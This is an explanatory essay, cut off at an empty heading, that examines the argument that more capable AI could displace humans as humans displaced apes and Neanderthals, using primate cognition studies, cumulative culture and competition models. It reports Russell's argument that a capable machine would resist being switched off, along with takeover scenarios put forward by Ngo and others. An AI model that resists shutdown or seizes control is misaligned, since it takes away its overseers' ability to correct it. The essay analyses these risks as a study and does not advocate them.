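# Could a more capable agent displace humans as humans displaced other species?

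## What does the argument from displaced species say?

According to the second species argument, artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Its proponents usually point to chimpanzees and gorillas, whose prospects now depend mostly on what people do with the forests they live in. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their strength has not protected them. Some proponents also point to the Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans who died out roughly 40,000 years ago. On the usual account, humans prevailed because they had better minds and cooperated better, and AI developers may one day build systems that surpass people in both respects. The argument is part of a wider debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

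Capability in this debate means what a group can bring about in the world, whether through individual intelligence, numbers, culture or tools. Displacement means that one group loses territory, resources or control to another, with extinction as the extreme case.

### The premises

The plainest statement of the argument appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies how AI may develop. Slightly reworded, the premises are these:

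1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because humans have superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will therefore come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.

If all three hold, AI will dominate humans.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, 2024) uses "dominate" to mean that where humans and other animals have conflicting claims on land, what the humans want tends to happen. This is a modest standard, since farmers who drain a marsh dominate its frogs even if they bear them no ill will and some of the frogs survive. Grace and colleagues also conclude that the future would "lose most of its value". That conclusion requires a judgement about what AI would do with its control, which the fate of frogs or gorillas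 does not provide.

The premise about humans and other animals is historical, and it combines an observation with a causal claim, which need different evidence. Anyone can observe that people prevail over gorillas, but someone could accept every fact about logging and zoos and still reject the claim that people prevail *because of* cognition and coordination. The step from humans to any species with superior abilities is a bold generalisation from a single case. Many species have come under human control, but only humans have ever exercised control on that scale. The premise about AI is a forecast about how capable AI systems will become and whether they will behave enough like a group with its own interests for the word "species" to fit.

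"Superior abilities" is vague as well. AI Impacts points out that a pocket calculator is better than every human at sums but does not dominate anyone. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Russell wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, yet "survive only because we deign to allow it". A species can evidently lose its position to another that is worse at some mental tasks.

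Russell's reply answers Kelly's objection but doesn't specify which abilities count. The researcher Richard Ngo addresses this in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He counts the abilities needed for the tasks humans use to maintain and exert control over the world. By that standard, AI could surpass people at chess, arithmetic or even scientific research without satisfying the premise, and could satisfy it while remaining worse than people at other things.

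### Four outcomes under one word

Displacement can end in four ways. A group may lose control of its future to another group, even if it lives comfortably. It may survive only in the places or roles the other group leaves to it. Its population may collapse, or it may go extinct.

Chimpanzees illustrate everything on that list except extinction. They have no say in where a government grants a logging concession or draws the boundary of a national park. They live in the forest that people have not yet cleared, and in reserves and zoos. Their numbers have fallen so far that conservation bodies class the species as endangered. Neanderthals did go extinct, although many living people carry a little Neanderthal DNA, and researchers disagree about how large a part modern humans played in their disappearance.

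So the conclusion depends partly on the choice of example. The chimpanzee example can support a loss of human control, but getting from there to human extinction takes a further argument. AI Impacts lists this gap among the objections, since powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out. The Neanderthal example does involve extinction, but its cause is much less certain. Writers often mix the two kinds of case. Russell's sentence about chimpanzees also mentions the species that humans have already exterminated, as though one fate led to the other.

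Surveys also combine these outcomes. One of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes this question and reports the answers 241 language models gave to it. A respondent who expects everyone to die and one who expects humanity to survive without power can give the same figure.

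### Who has used the argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about displacement by machines for years, without much alarm. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected robots to reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040 and described them as a possible "worthy successor" to humanity. The essay describes a comfortable retirement for everyone in the decades around that point. Taxes on fully automated companies pay for a universal pension, only humans vote, and laws built into the companies' software oblige them to behave. Superintelligence can grow without limit only away from Earth. A 1995 *Wired* profile, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, had a blunter headline about robots becoming as smart as people by 2040 and then displacing them.

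Moravec's later book *Robot* contains the harshest version of the comparison with other species. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", Moravec wrote, citing the marsupials of South America. He proposed that humans would be displaced economically. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. This would happen without any robot wanting people dead, but only in a completely free market. Moravec thought that governments could tax the robots' output and use the money to support people in style for a long while. Joy was more worried and presented the passage as a warning.

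In the 2010s the comparison moved to the great apes and became a standard way to introduce AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Oxford Martin School's page on the book, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. The page also describes an advantage that gorillas never had: "we get to make the first move". A year later Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch.

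Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised a similar worry for a different reason, in a passage that AI Impacts collects alongside Bostrom's. Altman wrote that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, in this case the position of dominant species. His version of the argument applies only if an AI wants that position or something that comes with it.

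Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now live at the mercy of humans. The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell's reasons for concern are about engineering and do not depend on the comparison with gorillas. He argues that developers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, that people cannot specify those objectives completely, and that a capable machine will protect itself from being switched off because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

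The name "second species" comes from Ngo, who called the argument plausible but complained that its usual form relies on vague concepts and intuitions. Ngo's own version has four premises, which the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* states in full:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
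3. By default, those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they will conflict with what people want.
4. The development of such agents would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo's list adds goals and a conflict between goals to the premises in the AI Impacts version, and it leaves out other species. Assuming for each premise that the earlier ones hold, Ngo was most confident that people will build such intelligent AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. Ngo's main doubt is therefore about motivation, which the AI Impacts version doesn't cover. Ngo also observed that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence.

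Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has used the comparison while being candid about its weaknesses. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith called it "suggestive, but far from airtight" and listed its problems. In 2024, in the first essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith reduced it to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and one conclusion, "That's scary." Carlsmith again said the logic was not tight, but kept the argument as an intuition pump, a way to draw out a reaction that a person can then examine. Carlsmith uses it when there is room for only two sentences on AI risk.

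People still use the argument from displaced species. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum post by a critic of the comparison, says many people today fear that AI will treat humans as humans have treated less intelligent species. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide better evidence in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. Seven chains from six speakers ended with AI as a successor species. In these, AI matches or exceeds people in broad domains, people no longer contribute anything necessary, and AI takes over the dominant role on Earth while humans become marginal or obsolete. This is closer to Moravec's account, in which humans become redundant, than to Bostrom's comparison with gorillas.

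Seven is a small number. The most common pessimistic mechanism in the study, a misaligned superintelligence that eliminates humanity, appeared in fourteen chains from twelve speakers, and the podcast's guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion. Koçak and colleagues also traced each disagreement between optimists and pessimists about existential risk to its roots. About 40% of the roots were causal claims and 26% were forecasts, while only 19% were claims about past or present fact. If that pattern holds for the second species argument, its users and critics mostly argue over the generalisation and the forecast, and spend little time examining the history of chimpanzees and Neanderthals.

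### What an analogy can establish

The argument from displaced species is an analogy. Humans are more capable than chimpanzees and control what happens to them. AI may become more capable than humans, so it may come to control what happens to humans. Chimpanzees are far more like humans than any computer is, but this doesn't weaken the analogy, because the number of resemblances matters very little. The argument requires that the gap in capability gave humans control over chimpanzees, and that such a gap could also give AI control over humans, even though much else is different.

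Carlsmith gives the example that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Greater intelligence is therefore not enough by itself to give one species control over another. Humans had something more, perhaps abilities above some threshold or an accumulated culture. The argument's defenders have to say what it was and show that AI would have it too.

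They also have to address differences that might break the link. For Carlsmith, the most important is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they build and train AI. Carlsmith leaves open whether this control will be enough. Motives may also differ. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* makes the danger from superior intelligences conditional on their having "a human-like desire for domination and acquisition of resources", which humans had and AI might not.

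Despite these gaps, the analogy is useful because a single real case can prove that something is possible. The great apes lost control of their future to a more capable species, largely as a by-product of farming, logging and hunting. Their case also shows that a species is not safe just because it is stronger or was there first. The analogy cannot give a probability, because there is no set of comparable encounters to count. Carlsmith estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. These estimates came from six premises about incentives, alignment and deployment, none of which mentions another species.

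Ngo makes a related distinction between how likely the argument is to be correct and how seriously people should take it, using an illustration from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people could doubt that the message was genuine and that the aliens were hostile, and still have good reason to prepare. But Ngo argues that this reasoning does not justify making AI safety a major priority if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%, partly because Ngo suspects that a chance so low would mean the concepts behind the argument were confused.

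## Do humans dominate chimpanzees because they are more intelligent?

The first premise of the second species argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities. Chimpanzees and gorillas are a good test of this premise because biologists know fairly well what is reducing their numbers, and psychologists have given apes and humans the same tasks. The findings suggest that individual intelligence matters less than the comparison with apes usually implies, and that knowledge built up over generations matters more.

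### What happened to the apes

The estimates for the four chimpanzee subspecies in *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* add up to roughly 380,000 to 460,000 wild chimpanzees, though they come from surveys of different dates. About half are eastern chimpanzees. The western chimpanzee is in the worst position. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (Degrève, Erazo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subspecies declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800, and has disappeared from three of the eleven countries where it used to live.

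Western lowland gorillas are by far the most numerous gorilla subspecies, with about 362,000 animals in 2013. That was a third more than researchers had expected, but the population was shrinking by 2.7% a year, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's announcement *Massive Study Across Western Equatorial Africa Finds More Gorillas and Chimpanzees*. At that rate, the population would halve in about 25 years. Four-fifths of the region's gorillas and chimpanzees lived outside protected areas.

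The populations of the two eastern gorilla subspecies have moved in opposite directions. Fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a decline of about 60% in two decades, the German research institution Senckenberg reports in *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). Mountain gorillas numbered fewer than 620 in the 1980s and 1,063 in the censuses of 2015 and 2018. Preliminary results from a new census show a further rise, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

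*Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), the species' entry on the international Red List of threatened species, attributes the chimpanzee's decline to poaching, infectious disease and habitat loss from expanding human activities. *Chimpanzees and death* (Anderson, 2018) describes how people kill and injure chimpanzees. Hunters kill them for meat and traditional medicine, and kill an estimated five to ten for every infant they take alive to sell. Guns have made this easier than it was with spears and bows. Mining and logging companies open roads into the forest, which poachers then use. Many chimpanzees lose fingers, hands or feet in snares that hunters usually set for other animals.

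Much of this harm is a by-product of people pursuing other things. At Mount Nimba in Guinea, where law and local custom both forbid killing chimpanzees, hunters mostly want smaller mammals. The chimpanzees still avoid people, and Degrève and colleagues found them mainly on steep ground above 750 metres. The study's models also predict that chimpanzees and hunters are most likely to meet at these heights.

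Humans can harm chimpanzees through disease with even less intent. Chimpanzees catch respiratory viruses from researchers, park staff and tourists, and this transmission does not depend on the infected person's intelligence. At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzee deaths from respiratory disease fell sharply once people there followed stricter precautions.

A growing population can depend on human decisions as much as a shrinking one. Rangers, vets and cooperation between three governments made the mountain gorillas' recovery possible, and communities near the parks receive a share of the money tourists pay to see the animals. Senckenberg warns that without continued protection, these gains could quickly reverse and Grauer's gorillas would probably decline rapidly.

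Humans gained their dominance over chimpanzees very recently. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* estimates that the two species last shared an ancestor 7.65 million years ago, plus or minus a million, though other researchers put it nearer 6 million. *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. As late as 70,000 years ago, there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans, about as many as there are chimpanzees today (Klotz, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, 2026). Humans have therefore been dominant for only roughly the last 1% of the time since the split.

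People 70,000 years ago already had brains about as large as ours. If a large brain were enough, humans should have become dominant much sooner. Intelligence may still have been necessary, but something else must explain the timing.

### Apes and children on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the most direct comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, to distinguish between two explanations of human cognition. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case they should beat apes by a similar margin on every task. The other is that humans have a special talent for learning from one another. In that case, very young children, who have not yet absorbed much of their culture, should be ahead of apes on social tasks but about level with them on physical ones.

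The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved or raking in food with a stick, involved space, quantities and causes. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow someone's gaze, use gestures or work out what a person was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

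| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees even beat the children at some physical tasks, including adding quantities and using the stick, but the children were better at judging causes before they acted. The children also did better on all three social scales, which covered social learning, communication and understanding other minds.

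This is good evidence that children have an early advantage in learning from other people, but weaker evidence that humans and chimpanzees are otherwise equally intelligent. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers with years of brain growth ahead of them. Human adults are far better at physical reasoning than any chimpanzee, and testing toddlers cannot show how much of that difference comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain.

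The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably to apes on them. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Monkeys and ravens have much smaller brains than great apes, so either brain size matters much less than people think, or equal scores on these tasks can hide large differences in intelligence.

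A second experiment is better known, but its findings are less secure. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared at random positions, white squares replaced them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and 210 milliseconds is too short for the eyes to scan the screen.

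In a test of memory for briefly shown numerals, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% right even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds. Nine university students did worse as the display time shortened, and so did Ayumu's mother, Ai, who scored below the students' average. But Ayumu had practised with numerals since the age of four, while each student had a single session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports that chimpanzees performed about as well as seven-year-old children in a different task that needed little training.

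Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people is based on comparing one exceptional chimpanzee, Ayumu, with people who had practiced less. Russell's wider point holds without this result, but critics of the intelligence explanation should not rely on it either.

### Knowledge that no individual could invent

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture as the source of human power in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people are good at copying what others do, including practices whose purpose nobody fully understands, but not especially good at surviving by their own intelligence. Through this copying, which he calls cumulative culture, small improvements build up over generations into techniques that no single person could have worked out.

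Henrich cites European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had modern human brains and often good equipment, but didn't know which plants to eat or how to make them safe. Henrich also describes small, isolated populations that lost the ability to make complicated things such as boats when the people who knew how died, although the populations' intelligence hadn't changed. A commenter with a physics degree on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about the analogy with AI, admits to not knowing how to make bronze or stone tools.

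Henrich argues that culture also shaped the human body. Once people learned to cook and grind food, they could manage with smaller guts and feed larger brains. People with larger brains could learn more, which made a good memory for other people's techniques even more useful. Because brains and culture grew together, it is difficult to separate their contributions to human dominance.

The decline of the apes fits this explanation. A poacher did not invent his rifle and could not make one alone from ore and wood. The same is true of people who use chainsaws and mining trucks. If each generation of humans had to start again with nothing, people in the forests of West Africa would pose a much smaller threat to chimpanzees.

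Great apes also have traditions, including ways of using tools that differ between groups. But *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reports that children can come up with the apes' techniques unaided. If so, an ape may be able to reinvent them too, and the techniques need not have built up over generations. Tomasello (2007), who also worked on the comparison of apes and children, concludes that human cognition differs in the ability to collaborate and to learn through other people and their tools, rather than in greater individual brainpower.

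Newer research suggests that chimpanzees have the small beginnings of cumulative culture, which makes the line between them and humans less sharp. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box that took several steps to open. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each group, and 14 others learned to open the box. So chimpanzees can learn from each other a skill they had failed to invent, which is a basic requirement for cumulative culture. In the same year, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic traces of migration with the distribution of chimpanzee tool use, and argued that a few of the most complex techniques had built up in steps as animals moved between groups.

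Individual intelligence still matters in Henrich's explanation. Although a human child would be nearly powerless without a culture, chimpanzees gain little from living beside a human one. The sanctuary chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with humans, and they still scored half as well as toddlers on the social tasks.

This matters less to the second species argument than critics sometimes suppose, because the premise mentions coordination as well as cognition, and a species with better ways of storing and sharing knowledge would count as more capable. But it does change the comparison with AI. To stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, an AI would need more than better reasoning than any individual human. It would also need some advantage in accumulating and using knowledge.

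### One case, or a threshold

The human record may also be a poor basis for any general rule. If more intelligent animals tended to control less intelligent ones, we should see the same pattern elsewhere in nature. Anderson notes that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards were the main cause of chimpanzee deaths in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast over one five-year period. Chimpanzees sometimes drive leopards away, and a party of them killed a cub at Mahale in Tanzania, but they do not control where leopards live. Carlsmith points out that they don't control mice either. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

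*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* develops this objection. Its writer, who claims no expertise in animal behaviour, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area dominates the local ecosystem. Without such a pattern, humans are a single case. The closest to a second is the extinction of the Neanderthals, and researchers dispute how far culture caused it.

Klotz goes further and questions whether general intelligence helps a species at all in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for billions, while humans already face dangers of their own making. The comparison is uneven because it sets whole lineages against a single young species. It also measures survival, while the premise is about control, and horseshoe crabs have survived without deciding the fate of any other species.

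The usual reply to the single-case objection is that intelligence may have a threshold effect. Strength, teeth and speed of breeding matter more than intelligence for animals below the threshold. Once a species passes it, the species can keep adding to what it knows, and its other weaknesses gradually stop mattering. Chimpanzees, leopards, elephants and beetles are all below the threshold, so comparing them with each other reveals little about what happens when a species above it meets one below it.

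Simple arithmetic shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on half of everything it knows. The stock of techniques levels off at twenty, when each generation loses ten and invents ten. If each generation passes on 90%, the stock levels off at a hundred. If it passes on everything, the stock grows without limit, and the growth accelerates if people use old techniques to invent new ones. Real cultures are messier, but if animals copied each other more reliably, their knowledge could in principle keep growing instead of levelling off.

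This reply defends the claim about humans and other animals but somewhat weakens the claim about AI. If humans became dominant by crossing a threshold, an AI somewhat smarter than humans may not dominate them unless it crosses another threshold or gains its advantage in some other way. The forum post leaves open whether a second threshold exists, and its writer has seen no good reason to be, for instance, 90% confident that one does.

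### Can the step happen twice?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that a more capable agent could not displace humans as humans displaced other species. Vinding describes two differences between modern humans and chimpanzees as steps from zero to one. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent complex ideas and build sciences on them, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once. Later improvements may be large, but physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, and AI can make those predictions only a little better.

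Vinding therefore argues that humans would not be to AI what chimpanzees are to humans. A chimpanzee cannot understand an election or a particle accelerator, but humans can reason about minds far more powerful than their own, because any such mind must obey the laws of physics and will face limits that economics and game theory describe. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly. Vinding also thinks the comparison with chimpanzees leads people to overestimate the chance that one AI system will suddenly become far more powerful than everyone else, since human power grew from slow changes across whole societies.

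One difficulty is that chimpanzees may have a little cumulative culture rather than none, as research from 2024 suggests. If so, the gap between them and humans is partly one of degree, and a difference of degree led to one species controlling the other. Differences of degree could also matter between two groups that both accumulate knowledge. If one group's knowledge doubles every century and the other's doubles every year, within a few decades the slower group may be unable to compete.

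In Vinding's own chess example, too, a gap that is small compared with the whole range of ability can decide nearly every game. On the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games, a young beginner rates about 300 and the best human in history reached 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would reach about 3600. Because the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner, Vinding questions the idea that human ability spans a narrow range that AI will far exceed. But by Vinding's own figure, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time.

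Understanding may not protect a weaker group. Chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea recognise snares and sometimes disable them, and Anderson suggests that they may pass this knowledge down the generations. It helps them avoid injury but gives them no control over roads, farms or mines. Humans understand far more and also steer how AI is made, so they have options that chimpanzees never had, but these advantages depend on people acting on what they understand.

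The main reply to Vinding is that AI does not need to repeat the first step, because it starts with what humans have already accumulated. Developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* list further advantages:

- **Copying.** It takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, while a computer can copy a trained model in minutes. Whatever one model has learned, every copy has as well.
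- **Memory.** A single system can hold expert knowledge of many fields at once, and may notice connections that specialists miss. It does not lose its expertise through ageing or death.
- **Scale.** With more processors, an operator can run more copies or run the same ones faster.

Copying a model is most directly relevant to cumulative culture because it removes much of the loss between generations. A model's knowledge stays intact as long as someone keeps the file, whereas human students forget, misunderstand and choose other careers. Henrich's isolated populations lost their boats because only a few people knew how to make them.

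AI's dependence on human writing also limits it. Another reader in the same discussion observes that someone in 1950 with the computers and code for a modern language model would have had no internet to train it on, and the result might have been of little use. Memorising a vast record is also different from learning new things easily. If AI could only absorb and rearrange what people had written, human culture would limit what it could do.

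By 2023, AI had already found something that was not in the human record. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs and other software scores them. The best programs go back to the model as a starting point for further attempts. The researchers tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks how many points a grid with three positions along each dimension can hold if no three of the points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found an arrangement of 512 points. The largest previously known had 496, so the model had no arrangement of that size to copy.

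Alexander Novikov and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a later Google DeepMind system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method, which had stood since 1969, needs 49 when applied twice.

These results meet one condition for cumulative culture, since AI has added something that later work can build on. They also give some support to Vinding, because humans posed both problems and could learn from the answers. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a program that FunSearch had written for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in its solution and used it to find even better ones. Chimpanzees, by contrast, have never improved a human invention. So far, people can use what AI discovers, and those discoveries add to a stock of knowledge that humans and AI share.

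How long that lasts depends on speed. One reader of the forum post imagines waking for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few of those days the reader would probably be overwhelmed, even though nobody else had become more intelligent. AI may come closest to producing this effect in mathematics, because software can check a proof as soon as a model has written it. Humans took land from the apes with guns, roads and farms, and AI cannot build or test such things as quickly as it can check a proof.

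## Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

In some ways, the disappearance of the Neanderthals fits the second species argument better than the decline of the apes does. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made tools and lived on much the same resources as modern humans. They vanished as a distinct population within several thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe. Modern humans may have replaced them by being more intelligent, as people often conclude, but researchers have shown that better tools, larger numbers, interbreeding or chance could have produced the same outcome.

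### Arrivals, overlap and disappearance

Neanderthals originated in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago, while modern humans evolved in Africa and left it more than once. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) reports modern human remains from 120,000 years ago in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) cites genetic traces of interbreeding from as early as 250,000 to 200,000 years ago. These early lineages outside Africa died out. The ranges of the two populations probably overlapped in the Levant for tens of thousands of years, but modern humans did not replace the Neanderthals there during that time.

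The expansion that gave rise to all living non-Africans began 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, and even then some of the early groups did not last. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) describes a woman who lived about 45,000 years ago at Zlatý kůň in Czechia and whose group seems to have left no descendants in later populations. People who lived at Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria 46,000 to 43,000 years ago were more closely related to East Asians than to later Europeans. Modern humans apparently entered Europe in several waves, not all of which succeeded.

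Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together. Geneticists have sequenced six early modern humans who lived in Eurasia while Neanderthals were still there, and four of the six had recent Neanderthal ancestors. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two recent estimates of when modern humans acquired most of their Neanderthal DNA, one between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago and the other between 49,000 and 45,000.

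Most researchers now date the Neanderthals' disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Some have argued that they survived later in southern Iberia, and *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* puts their survival there until about 36,000 years ago. Such late dates are hard to trust because bones this old are close to the limit of radiocarbon dating, where a trace of recent carbon can make a sample look thousands of years too young. One Neanderthal bone from the Goyet cave in Belgium was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, probably because somebody had varnished it. A second bone from the cave, with identical mitochondrial DNA, was dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

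Estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped vary with the dates and area used. Currie and Meneganzin put the overlap at 6,000 years or more in Europe, and up to 20,000 if the Levant is included. Kolodny and Feldman use 10,000 to 15,000 years for the two regions together. The two groups need not have shared the same valleys during that time, and Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different places. Researchers judge every model of the extinction partly by whether it predicts an overlap of about the right length.

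The newest genetic evidence comes from *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten new mitochondrial genomes from sites in Belgium, France, Germany and Serbia with 49 already known. Children inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals in the comparison belonged to a single lineage that stretched from Spain to the Caucasus and began to branch about 65,000 years ago, give or take roughly 10,000 years. Archaeological sites also became concentrated in southern France during a very cold period between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, then spread out again.

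Fotiadou and colleagues infer that the Neanderthals shrank to a small population in south-western France, which later repopulated Europe. The Neanderthals' effective population size, a measure of how many individuals were passing on their genes, then fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago to a minimum about 42,000 years ago.

Neanderthals therefore recovered from one collapse but not from the next. One obvious difference is that modern humans were present the second time, and another is that the later Neanderthals had much less genetic variety. The study helps to date the final decline, but mitochondrial DNA is only a small part of the genome, and competition, cold or bad luck could have produced the same curve.

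### The arithmetic of competition

Ecologists usually describe competition between two populations with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For the first population, the equation is:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which the first one grows or shrinks.
- r₁ is the growth rate of the first population when it has plenty of everything.
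- K₁ is its carrying capacity, the number of members its surroundings could support if the other population were absent.
- a₁₂ is the effect of one member of the second population on the first, compared with the effect of one extra member of the first. A value of 1 means that the outsider uses up just as much of what the first population needs. A value of 0 means that it uses up none.

The expression in the outer brackets is the share of the room that is still free. It is close to 1 when the land is nearly empty and 0 when it is full. If it is negative, the population shrinks. The second population has a twin equation with the numbers exchanged:

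dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Suppose that the land could support 1,000 members of the first group or 1,100 of the second, and that each group affects the other equally, so that both competition terms have the same value, a. The populations eventually settle at these sizes:

| Competition between the groups (a) | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 800 |
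| 0.9 | about 53 | about 1,053 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,100 |

When a is 1, the first group stops growing once the two groups total 1,000 members, but the second can grow until they total 1,100. As the second group grows, it pushes the total above 1,000, and the first group shrinks until nobody in it is left. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* states the principle that complete competitors cannot coexist over the long term.

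When a is 0.5, individuals compete more with their own group than with the other, perhaps because the groups hunt partly different animals. With populations of 600 and 800, the total pressure on the first group is 600 + 0.5 × 800 = 1,000, and the total pressure on the second is 800 + 0.5 × 600 = 1,100. Each equals the group's carrying capacity, so both populations stop changing. In this example the first group survives as long as a is below 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. Just under that limit, at a = 0.9, the model predicts a first group of only about 53, which one bad winter could wipe out.

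A 10% difference in carrying capacity is therefore enough to drive the first group extinct if the two groups need the same things. The second group might owe its extra 10% to intelligence, but warmer clothing, a broader diet or a body that needs less food would have the same effect. The extinction can also be very slow. If both groups could grow by 1% a year on empty land, the first group in the a = 1 case would eventually shrink by only 0.1% a year, halving about every 700 years, so hardly anyone would notice within a lifetime.

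### Did modern humans crowd them out?

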